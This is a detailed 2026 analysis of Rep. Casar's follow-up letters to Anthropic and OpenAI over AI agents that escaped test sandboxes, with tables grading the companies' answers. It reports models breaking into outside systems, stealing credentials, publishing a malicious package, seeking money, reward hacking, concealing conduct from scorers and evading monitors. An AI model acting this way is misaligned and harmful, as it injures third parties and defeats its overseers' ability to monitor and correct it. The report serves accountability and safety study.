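Casar signed the follow-up letter alone. He called the reply "insufficient", complained that Anthropic had not fully answered a majority of the questions, and asked for full responses by September 15. His specific complaints correspond to nine of the 17 questions, a narrow majority.

Two of Casar's complaints raise sensible follow-up questions, but they go partly beyond the questions in the original letter. He faulted Anthropic for not saying which period, models and types of evaluation its review of 141,006 runs had covered. On this point, the August 10 letter (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) contains only the broader question of whether Anthropic had found every unauthorised action and on what basis it could say so. Casar also wrote "We ask again" before asking whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual activity before July 23, but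 the question he cited, number 4, was about whether anyone had warned the company of the risk.

#### The logs

Casar was right that Anthropic had not released the logs. The company had not even published the redacted Mythos 5 transcript it had promised for early August. It published the transcript on September 9, nearly five weeks late.

Anthropic was withholding the other transcripts to protect the victims. That is a good reason to withhold records that contain credentials and customer data, but it does not explain the delay in releasing a transcript that Anthropic had already decided it could publish. It also does not fully explain why the task prompts were missing, since they described fictional companies. In one incident the fictional company had the same name as the real victim, but Anthropic could have removed the name.

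The delay also left question 15, about money, open for longer than necessary. In September Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had tried to use credentials for online payment processors and had looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. That sounds more like attempted theft than the July wording, "several different means", did.

#### Boundary crossings and internal systems

Casar gave the most weight to question 10, in which the members asked how often in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised boundary. He said Anthropic's reply did not address it. Anthropic also gave no count in its August 31 or September 9 posts, and did not explain why.

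In an April update on the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic had already written that the model sometimes took "concerning actions to work around obstacles to task success", and had acknowledged errors in its own monitoring and security processes. Its Risk Report, published on August 14, ten days before the reply, covered the period to July 15. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

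The August 31 post came closest to an answer. Anthropic had run automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. In evaluations that ran inside its sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It found "various" configuration errors that models had made use of, none of which led to a break-in elsewhere. But the members had asked about a whole year, and about training and everyday internal use as well as evaluations. The question's loose wording hardly justified leaving it unanswered. Anthropic could probably have given the members a partial count, with heavy qualifications and an explanation of its limits.

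Anthropic had better reason to be careful about a related demand to affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Such an assurance would have been false. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident a week later, and in October it reported incidents involving government systems, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

In the second part of question 10, the members asked which internal systems a compromised model could use to influence the training or safety testing of a later one. Casar wrote that the reply did not address this part either. Anthropic's public statements address a narrower point. In July it said that the evaluations in question ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. That is reassuring about the models being tested, but the members had asked about models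 that Anthropic's staff use for their work.

Those models have wide access to the company's software. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), citing the August Risk Report, reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to Anthropic's production codebases. A model in that position could in principle insert a flaw into the tools that train or test its successor. On August 31, Anthropic described some protections, including automated review of infrastructure code before deployment and sandboxes or filters for its most autonomous internal agents. It did not identify the systems at risk. A public list might help attackers, but Anthropic did not give that reason, and it could have avoided the problem by briefing the members privately.

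#### The experiments

The complaint about missing experimental results was accurate on September 2, but Anthropic shared results on September 9. It had explained in the August 31 post that it wanted its analysis to be thorough and would share more in the coming weeks.

A delay of 16 days after the reply is short for work of this kind. But Anthropic publicly named two alignment failures on August 31, and it probably did not reach that view entirely in the week after it wrote to Congress. It could probably have told Casar that its July explanation was in doubt.

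Besides Mythos 5, the results mattered for the unreleased research model, whose decision to stop its attack had given Anthropic some optimism in July. When Anthropic later restarted that model from points in the same run, the model continued the attack in most cases. The company acknowledged that the original decision to stop may have been lucky. Members of Congress therefore had only the more encouraging account of that incident until September.

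#### Guarantees and self-improving AI

Casar wrote that the reply was "silent on both" of the commitments in question 7, which covered safeguards that would guarantee no repetition and whether Anthropic would keep pursuing recursively self-improving AI before it had them. The missing guarantee matters little, but the silence on self-improving AI is harder to excuse because Anthropic had a position on closely related matters.

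In its August 31 post, Anthropic urged AI developers to agree soon on a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for pacing their work. It added that some of its senior leaders had signed a letter calling for more coordination. Anthropic thus supported a joint slowdown but did not say what it would do if other developers did not slow down, which was closer to what the members wanted to know.

The Risk Report gives a partial answer. According to Benzinga, Anthropic said that AI assistance had made its internal research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled. People still direct this research, so it falls short of the fully self-improving AI that the members seem to have had in mind, but it is a step in that direction, and Anthropic gave no sign of stopping. Its reply could have explained where it drew the line between AI-assisted research and fully self-improving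 AI.

#### The new requests

OpenAI's technical report of August 26 prompted Casar to add some demands. He asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and, if so, who was responsible for reviewing them. He also asked about the status of the unreleased research model, and whether Anthropic would hold back training runs or deployments comparable to those OpenAI had delayed until METR finished its review. A general halt was already unlikely after the August 31 post, since most of the suspended training had resumed. Casar also asked Anthropic to commit to a date for a report as detailed as OpenAI's, with a complete timeline, the experimental results and METR's full findings.

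### The 17 questions as of September 2

The table is based on everything Anthropic had made public by September 2 and on Casar's description of the reply. No question counts as fully answered on that basis, partly because most have several parts. On the eight questions about which Casar made no specific complaint, Anthropic may have said more in the reply than in its public posts.

| Question | Status | Casar complained | Public position on September 2 |
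|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timeline | Partly answered | No | Dates of discovery and notification, but no full timeline of each attack |
| 2. Other internal uses of the models | Not determinable | No | Extensive internal use of the most capable models; no details for these three |
| 3. Chances to halt the attacks | Partly answered | No | Measures that could have helped, but no stopping point for each attack |
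| 4. Earlier warnings | Not answered | Yes | No information |
| 5. Checks on Irregular's environment | Partly answered | No | Better checks could have helped; no account of those Anthropic made |
| 6. Irregular's failure to notice | Partly answered | No | Both firms could have reviewed records better; no details of Irregular's monitoring |
| 7. Prevention and self-improving AI | Partly answered | Yes | Detailed safeguards, but no guarantee or commitment on self-improving AI |
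| 8. Monitoring | Partly answered | No | Usual monitoring was off; evasion in earlier tests remained unclear |
| 9. Aims, prompts and reasoning | Partly answered | Yes | Summaries and short quotations, but no full prompts or transcripts |
| 10. Boundary crossings and systems at risk | Not answered | Yes | No count and no list of systems |
| 11. Safety training and tools | Partly answered | No | Safety training in place and filters off; no full list of tools or credentials |
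| 12. Unknown software flaws | Partly answered | No | No complex flaws exploited in the incidents; no count for the wider evaluations |
| 13. Other incidents | Partly answered | Yes | Three incidents, with no assurance that the search was complete |
| 14. Rules for reporting incidents | Not determinable | Yes | Victims notified on July 27; Casar called the answer on internal rules incomplete |
| 15. Attempts to obtain money | Not determinable | Yes | Only "several different means"; Casar called the answer incomplete |
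| 16. Evidence beyond transcripts | Partly answered | Yes | Experiments under way, but no detailed results |
| 17. Remaining unknowns | Partly answered | Yes | Open questions about what the models believed, listed on August 31 |

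## OpenAI's answer of August 31, a week after the deadline

OpenAI answered Casar and Matsui on August 31, seven days late. Casar gave that date in a September 2 response that his office published. Some reports, including The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026), dated OpenAI's letter September 2, but that was when Casar's office made it public. It is unknown whether the two sides had agreed to an extension. Casar didn't mention one or complain about the delay. The extra week let OpenAI cite the reports that it and outside investigators had published on August 26, two days after the deadline.

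### What the letter said

This account draws on Casar's response and on Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026), written by journalists who had reviewed the letter.

OpenAI told the lawmakers that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities" for AI systems. It promised to monitor more closely how its models complete tasks, including the tools they use and the steps they follow. It also said it had made the internet harder for models to reach during safety tests. The answer did not include a log of the attack.

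For many other questions, OpenAI referred the members to published material: its talk at Black Hat, its August 26 post, the assessment by METR and Redwood Research, and technical reports from Hugging Face and JFrog, the developer of Artifactory. This is fair if the cited document contains the answer, and some of these documents are very detailed. But the members had to work out which document answered which question, and several questions had no answer in any of them.

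The shutdown tools made headlines, although The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI had already announced them on August 26. The tools were unfinished, and people still decided whether to stop a test. They would leave the decision to shut down a model with OpenAI, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act, which members of Congress had proposed, would let the homeland security secretary order a company to shut one down after certain incidents.

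### What OpenAI disclosed on August 26

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarizes a 38-page technical report published the same day. The two documents answer most of the members' questions about the timeline and show that the trouble began two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

#### The missed warnings

On May 12, during training, an agent needed a file it could not reach. It left a note in Artifactory, the software package service, asking other agents for the file. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. OpenAI had given the agents shared login details for the service, so they did not have to exploit a flaw to do this.

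By May 26, agents had worked out how to make Artifactory, which had its own internet connection, send requests to outside sites for them. The same day, agents in another research project used the exposed credentials of six Hugging Face users to create a repository on the site and run a relay to the internet there. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July attack.

An internal team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access in late May. Two alerts followed:

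- **June 27.** A security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- **July 5.** Heavy agent activity had knocked Artifactory offline the night before, and staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt the service, removed the shared login details and blocked the known routes of attack. Hacking tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet early the next day.

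Casar wrote that OpenAI allowed testing to continue after both alerts. That is accurate for the June 27 alert, but after the July 5 alert OpenAI paused its hacking tests and then restarted them.

The restart is harder to defend than Casar's summary suggests, because some OpenAI staff already knew of the message board. One team had seen it in May, and the staff who investigated the June alert had identified it again. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know of the board or grasp its significance.

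#### Who discovered the attack first

The technical report shows that Hugging Face found the breach before OpenAI did. Agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's internal systems on July 11 and were active there until July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether OpenAI's own data was affected. OpenAI's security tool raised an alert on July 19, but staff didn't connect the activity to Hugging Face until July 20.

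The July 19 alert concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from one of OpenAI's cloud services.

Some of the agents that day ran on a third model, also unreleased, from the same family as OpenAI's next model, Astra. They found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator access. The members had asked whether models had left material that later ones could use, and whether OpenAI's forthcoming model was related to those in the incident. OpenAI stressed that the third model differed from Astra in its later training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour.

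#### Why the agents kept going

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. About 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked on a task, the more likely they were to join the message board.

Most already had the secret string they were supposed to retrieve, because they had worked out how the test generated it. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the string. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

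OpenAI also found that training had rewarded similar conduct. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate some software broke into where the original was stored, copied it and earned a high reward. Attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during one of the training runs for the prototype, the unreleased model that drove the attack. OpenAI therefore bears some responsibility for the agents' aims as well as for the weak test environment.

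OpenAI also tested its usual safeguards and found that models' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they were given ChatGPT's standard instructions and software setup. OpenAI had reason to switch off its hacking filters, but less reason to leave out instructions about acceptable conduct, because a model can follow such instructions and still attempt its assigned task.

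#### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's main procedural change concerns automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning and actions. These monitors did not run on the tests in question. OpenAI calculated that the monitors' current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

Under the new rule, the most severe alerts go to staff on call around the clock. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI was also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

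The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which is an improvement on June 27, when staff knew the activity was real and still let it run. But OpenAI described the rule in connection with its reasoning monitors, while the June and July 19 alerts each came from a conventional security tool. OpenAI was also still developing the criteria for which behaviour requires escalation. It had not published enough detail to determine whether the rule would have stopped the June run.

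### The METR and Redwood investigation

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, over three visits between July 29 and August 16. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data. OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the events of May and the later attack on its own infrastructure. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or how well OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation had worked.

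The investigators could not run the prototype, which OpenAI had locked away, or search the company's systems themselves. They requested data and OpenAI supplied it. METR estimated that the transcripts captured slightly more than 90% of agents' activity on the main message board during the period. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. Senator Blumenthal (2026) later accused the company of taking steps to limit independent accountability.

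METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. Its investigators acknowledged worrying that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said this worry had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

The AI agents that did much of the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it read, so its summaries may be too charitable to them.

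METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on the prototype and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are more reliable than METR's account of the agents' motives, which depended more on how the analysing model selected and interpreted the evidence.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, believing that it would help the group. The investigators also found that agents had tried to conceal their conduct, apparently to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. Casar did not mention this distinction. He added that no agent had alerted a human. According to OpenAI, however, some agents refused to take part, and some took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data.

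### Casar's objections of September 2

In a letter he again signed alone, Casar called OpenAI's reply "insufficient", listed nine unanswered questions as examples and set the same September 15 deadline as for Anthropic. Most of the complaints are accurate when checked against OpenAI's published reports, though a few need qualifying.

#### The logs and the outside investigation

OpenAI had not released the logs. By mid-August it had assembled more than a thousand unredacted transcripts for METR, so collecting them was no longer an obstacle. Redacting them all would have been a huge job, since many run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. But OpenAI could have published a few edited transcripts, as Anthropic had promised to do with one of its own.

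Casar also complained, correctly, that the investigators had not seen all the models' output, but the gaps within the agreed period were small. The limit on dates mattered more, because it kept outsiders from examining why OpenAI had missed the signs in May.

#### How often models crossed their boundaries

Casar wrote that OpenAI had not answered two questions: how many times the models in the incidents, or related ones, had reached the internet without permission, and how often any internally used model had crossed its boundaries in the past year. In a footnote to its reply, OpenAI acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but did not describe or count them.

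OpenAI's technical report describes several of those events, so some of the missing details were public. The report gives no total for either question, but OpenAI could probably have given at least an estimate, because it had run its monitors over millions of past training and test runs and published charts of how the rate of some misconduct changed during training.

OpenAI also did not list the internal systems through which a compromised model could influence the training or testing of a later one. Its technical report incidentally identifies one, Artifactory, where agents replaced a trusted test program with a version they controlled in July. OpenAI found no evidence that any other test had used the replacement, but the episode shows that the members' concern was realistic.

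#### Monitoring that had reportedly been disconnected

According to Casar, no OpenAI document had described, confirmed or denied the reported cases in which monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests. The August 26 reports do not mention these cases. The reasoning monitors were not running in July, but that is a separate issue from the reported disconnections.

The silence matters more because on July 19 agents read secrets that included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The report contains no indication that the agents used these credentials to interfere with monitoring.

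#### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI still had not published a risk level for the prototype, the date of any classification, or the name of whoever classified it. Only the risk level for GPT-5.6 was public.

This omission is difficult to justify, because OpenAI had already discussed the highest risk level for models it had not yet released. In its August 26 post, it wrote that its Astra-class models "may have cyber-critical capabilities". Saying the same of the prototype would have raised the question of whether OpenAI had broken its own policy on developing such models. That may explain the omission, though OpenAI gave no reason.

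#### The task prompt and scoring

Casar was right that OpenAI and METR had described the prompt and scoring without releasing them. But METR's description does answer part of the question, because it shows that the agents had not been told to win by any means. The instructions limited them to one specified flaw in the target software and warned that succeeding any other way would count as failure.

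The description does not show whether the prompt also told agents to stay off the internet or leave other organisations alone. The exact wording matters, as it did in Anthropic's incidents. Neither OpenAI nor METR explained why the prompt itself had to stay private.

#### Law enforcement and government agencies

According to Casar, OpenAI's reply did not name any authority that the company had informed. The August 26 reports do not name one either, although they describe OpenAI's contacts with Hugging Face, JFrog and other affected companies. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, so the FBI could have known of the attack without hearing from OpenAI. OpenAI may still have informed an authority without saying so.

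Casar (2026) and the other members had also asked about foreign agencies in their August 10 letter. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Next Web wrote that it was unsettled whether this duty covered the attack, because OpenAI had never put the prototype on the market.

#### Whether OpenAI had found everything

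OpenAI gave no assurance that it had identified every unauthorised action. Its caution was sensible, because it reported shutting down all work with the prototype's model family by July 23 but then found another version still running, which it shut down on July 29.

But the members had also asked what prevented a complete accounting, which OpenAI could have explained without promising to provide one. In support, Casar wrote that METR listed as an open question whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. METR had actually listed this among the topics its investigation did not cover, so its report is not evidence either way. A remark by an OpenAI staff member, published by Time and quoted by Blumenthal, suggests a pattern: "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while".

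#### Stolen credentials and data

Casar asked what the models had kept and where it had gone. OpenAI had answered part of this question. Agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face, posted some private data in public datasets on its site, and stored other material in a hijacked account at another company. They also copied a large private file of test material into OpenAI's research environment.

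OpenAI said it had preserved the public files from the hijacked account as evidence and had begun removing them. It did not say whether outsiders had copied any of the exposed data, or whether it still held Hugging Face's data and, if so, planned to return or delete it.

#### Guarantees and self-improving AI

Casar said the reply was "silent on both" a guarantee against recurrence and the pursuit of recursively self-improving AI. The missing guarantee means little, as with Anthropic. OpenAI's August 26 post contains some commitments relevant to self-improving AI. The company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards. It also wrote of "pacing capabilities when needed".

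These steps slow the development of more capable models, at least temporarily. The members had asked whether OpenAI would let AI systems take over building their successors before it had adequate safeguards, and the steps do not address that.

### The 23 questions as of September 2

The grades take into account both the reply, as Reuters and Casar described it, and the reports OpenAI referred the members to. "Not determinable" means the published reports leave a question open and neither Reuters nor Casar indicated whether the reply addressed it.

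| Question | Status | Casar complained | Public position on September 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timeline and data taken | Partly answered | Yes | Dates for the main steps, but no full account of what was kept |
| 2. Models involved | Answered | No | Two separate models and the role of each; no public name for the prototype |
| 3. Other internal uses of the models | Partly answered | No | Prototype used by a few researchers; no list of uses for GPT-5.6 Sol |
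| 4. Unauthorised internet access | Not answered | Yes | Examples from May to July, but no count |
| 5. Chances to halt the attack | Answered | No | Missed early signals; reasoning monitors could have raised the alarm a day ahead |
| 6. Earlier warnings | Partly answered | No | Internal observations in late May; nothing on outside warnings |
| 7. Prevention and self-improving AI | Partly answered | Yes | Detailed safeguards, but no guarantee or commitment on self-improving AI |
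| 8. Monitoring | Partly answered | Yes | Reasoning monitors not running; nothing on disconnected systems |
| 9. Known ability to move between servers | Partly answered | No | Signs in May and June; unclear what OpenAI concluded from them |
| 10. First knowledge of sandbox escapes | Answered | No | Internal team's observations in late May; dates for the later fixes |
| 11. Preparedness classification | Not answered | Yes | No level, date or decision-maker for the prototype |
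| 12. Aims, prompt and scoring | Partly answered | Yes | Long analysis and short excerpts, but no full prompt or transcripts |
| 13. Boundary crossings and systems at risk | Not answered | Yes | No count for the year and no list of systems |
| 14. Safety training and tools | Partly answered | No | Filters off and main tools described; some training details withheld |
| 15. Notes for later models | Partly answered | No | Message boards and leftover code described; reported escape notes not addressed |
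| 16. Unknown software flaws | Partly answered | No | Flaws reported to JFrog; no total and no mention of the federal cybersecurity agency |
| 17. Accounts entered in other evaluations | Not determinable | No | Services and circumstances not identified |
| 18. Other incidents | Partly answered | Yes | Several earlier events, with no assurance that the search was complete |
| 19. Paused training | Answered | No | Pause went beyond the prototype; some work resuming under new controls |
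| 20. Links to the forthcoming model | Partly answered | No | A relative of Astra took part on July 19; prototype's relation to Astra not stated |
| 21. Reporting rules | Partly answered | Yes | Weaknesses in escalation admitted; no government agency named |
| 22. Compliance with the framework | Partly answered | No | Stronger safeguards against misalignment; nothing on measuring long-range autonomy |
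| 23. Remaining unknowns | Partly answered | No | Review of the company's response still under way; no full list |

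## The September 15 deadline and what the companies disclosed later

No second written answer from either company is on public record, but either could have sent one without anyone publishing it. The August replies became public because Casar's office posted links to them. Neither Casar nor Matsui has made any known comment on whether the companies met the new deadline. The latest known statement from either of them about the replies is the September 2 press release from Casar's office.

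Anthropic published a great deal of new material on September 9, six days before the deadline. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) answers several of the members' questions, although Anthropic presented it as research rather than a reply to Congress. The company also disclosed a fourth break-in.

### The fourth incident

The fourth incident took place in January 2026, about three months before the earliest one in Anthropic's reply to Casar. It involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, a version saved partway through training. The test came from the same outside firm as the others and had the same kind of unintended internet connection.

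The model accidentally gave its target machine a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which made the target unreachable and the task impossible. The model recognised this and issued a command to end the task, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the software that ran the test. The model tried to end the task seven more times during the run.

Meanwhile, the model looked for other ways to finish. It found a route to the internet and reached a machine belonging to an organisation that had no part in the test. A password in a file on that machine gave the model administrator access. It then collected more credentials, changed settings to make the machine easier to enter, and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the model used up its token allowance.

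Anthropic was less concerned about this incident than about the other three, largely because the model had tried to stop. That is a reasonable judgement of the model, but the incident still reflects badly on the company. Besides the open connection, a broken command in Anthropic's own software kept the model working on a task it had tried to abandon.

The model was still careless about whom it might harm. Unlike Mythos 5, it never described its surroundings as simulated, but in 87% of its reasoning passages it treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise. Only about 1% mentioned the possibility that the machines belonged to an unrelated party, and none addressed whether the attack was authorised. Anthropic has studied this run less closely than the others.

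### Whether Anthropic knew of it on August 24

On September 2, Casar asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic could not, and its publications do not show whether it already knew that when it replied on August 24.

The July review of about 141,000 transcripts used AI agents to search, and they missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering records for METR, then scanned it and found the January attack. Anthropic did not give an exact date for either step. Its account explicitly dates only the discovery of the missed transcripts to August, but The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also put the discovery of the attack in that month.

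The other documents don't show whether Anthropic's staff found the attack before or after the company's August 24 reply. According to Casar's follow-up letter, published by his office, that reply dated the earliest incident to April. Anthropic's August 31 post mentioned three incidents, but only in describing what the company had reported on July 30, and that description was still accurate. If staff found the attack after August 24, the reply reflected what the company knew. If they found it earlier, they may still have been confirming it or trying to reach the victim. Anthropic could resolve the question by disclosing when staff found the attack.

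### The search of 481 million transcripts

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as training tasks, the logs of agents that other agents had started, and many evaluations unrelated to hacking.

The search first flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed those transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

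This is a far better basis for an answer than the July review, but the wording allows for any number of less serious cases, so it can't replace the count House Democrats requested in question 10.

Using Claude as the reviewer is another weakness, because the monitor that would have missed the Mythos 5 attack was also built on a Claude model. That monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions when it could read the reasoning behind them, and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning. Anthropic did not say whether the reviewers in the large search could read the reasoning. They did, however, find the Mythos 5 attack again.

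In October Anthropic went on to report incidents involving government systems, so its September total did not stand for long.

### What the models believed

In July, Anthropic attributed the attacks mainly to the models' belief that their surroundings were simulated. The September experiments support a different explanation for each of the three models Anthropic studied in depth.

#### Mythos 5

In Anthropic's re-runs, evidence of a real internet barely changed what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic also paused the transcript of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the malicious package, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by its 250th action and was close to zero when it published the package at around action 1,400, although it had gathered more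 evidence of a real internet by then.

Its answers also depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers, but in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note. When it acknowledged some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back what it had said in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was proceeding anyway, it called the estimate a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

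The interpretability work was less conclusive. Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's internal states into English. The model had explicitly called its surroundings simulated during 234 actions, and for 44 of those the tool's output indicated that the surroundings were real. But the tool can invent things, and Anthropic treated the result only as a hint that the model had doubts it did not write down.

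None of this shows deliberate lying, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

#### The unreleased research model

The research model's beliefs did affect its actions. When the test environment automatically shut down the model's target after 24 hours, the model went looking for it, reached the internet and spent a long time testing whether what it found was real. It decided that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet. A separate copy of the model, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, judged that 66% of the pieces pointed to the real internet, compared with only 31% for the original.

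Researchers re-ran the model from the point where it had identified a real company, and it stopped again within ten actions in 5.5% of the re-runs. It never stopped when they replaced the company's name with a fictional one, and it always stopped when they inserted into its reasoning a statement that the company was real.

In a further experiment, Anthropic gave the model a command for ending an impossible task and promised no penalty for using it. The model used it every time, within four turns of losing its target. Opus 4.6 had looked for such an exit in January and found that it did not work. A working exit would be an easy safeguard to add, but probably not a sufficient one. When Anthropic offered the command later, while the model was already debating whether the internet was real, the model used it within ten turns only 40% of the time.

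#### Opus 4.7

Opus 4.7 had recognised from the start that its target was real, so a belief that it was in a simulation could not explain its attack. Its behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission. In re-runs of the original transcript, it acted against the real company's site about 69% of the time. A registration record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading without changing anything. A direct instruction from the test's operator cut the rate to zero.

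In only 1.5% of re-runs did the model question, unprompted, who owned the site or whether it had authorisation. When researchers pressed it on who had given permission, it admitted every time that its actions were not permitted.

Anthropic also described the damage in more detail. In the run it studied most closely, Opus 4.7 downloaded the email addresses of all the application's users, collected chat histories and deleted a user account. The model also found accounts that other intruders appeared to have created. Anthropic suspected these intruders were other AI agents.

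Clear statements of what is off limits would probably have stopped Opus 4.7, but they would be less dependable for Mythos 5, which often ignored a reminder of its limits after acting for a few more turns.

### A training decision, and tests of newer models

Anthropic identified a training decision that probably made Mythos 5's biased reasoning worse. It had trained two versions of the model. The first was trained on tasks designed to teach limits. In some, a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible, and the model earned its reward only if it accepted failure without trying to get round the obstacle. The second version's training left out these tasks and penalised unnecessary clarifying questions.

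The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and it became Mythos 5. Anthropic now believes that removing the tasks was a mistake and likely contributed to the model's unusually poor conduct. Anthropic later trained an experimental version on a wider range of such tasks. That version averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for Mythos 5.

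This adds to the July announcement, which stressed that each model kept its safety training. That was true, but Mythos 5 had received less of one relevant kind of safety training than it might have.

Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents to test its newer models. In a hacking exercise that the model could solve only by going outside its stated limits, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively. In a second set of tasks that didn't involve hacking, Mythos 5 tried to escape its sandbox in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

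The improvement looks real, but the absolute rates are hard to interpret because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic cannot easily test what a model would do if it were sure its victims were real.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

By September 9 Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who are free to share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs.

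As Anthropic describes them, these terms are much more generous than the six days of date-limited access OpenAI allowed. Anthropic does not say in its description who decides what METR may publish.

No METR report on the four incidents is public as of early December. Anthropic did not say when the eight weeks began, but if they began around September 9, they ended in early November. The lack of a public report does not imply a missed deadline or a dispute, since the agreement allows extensions and the published terms set no date for a report.

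METR has published other work on Anthropic that readers could mistake for the investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's August report and described itself as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) bears on the members' question about self-improving AI. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors, but METR could still share its main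 conclusions about risk. If similar redaction rights apply to the incident investigation, Casar may get METR's conclusions without the "findings in full" he requested.

### The transcripts, and what Anthropic left out

The Mythos 5 transcript that Anthropic released on September 9 covers one of the seven runs in the four incidents. There is no known release of the other six transcripts or the network logs.

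According to the transcript and the accompanying assessment, Mythos 5 tried to get money by looking for cryptocurrency, trying credentials for payment processors, and entering a standard test card number at a checkout page it believed was simulated. The card attempt had little chance of succeeding because test numbers do not charge anyone. The model got no money and eventually found a free email provider that let it register without a phone number. Anthropic did not assess how close the other attempts came to working.

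The assessment also made the harm from the malicious package look less serious. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security companies that run new software in isolation to check it. On September 10, Anthropic corrected two details. The package had been available for less than an hour, not about 90 minutes, and the research model had got into only one of the neighbouring systems it attacked, not several.

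Several of the points Casar added on September 2 remained unanswered. Anthropic did not say what had happened to the research model, whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments, or whether it would hold back deployments until METR had finished. It already counted Mythos 5.1 among its production models when it announced the agreement with METR.

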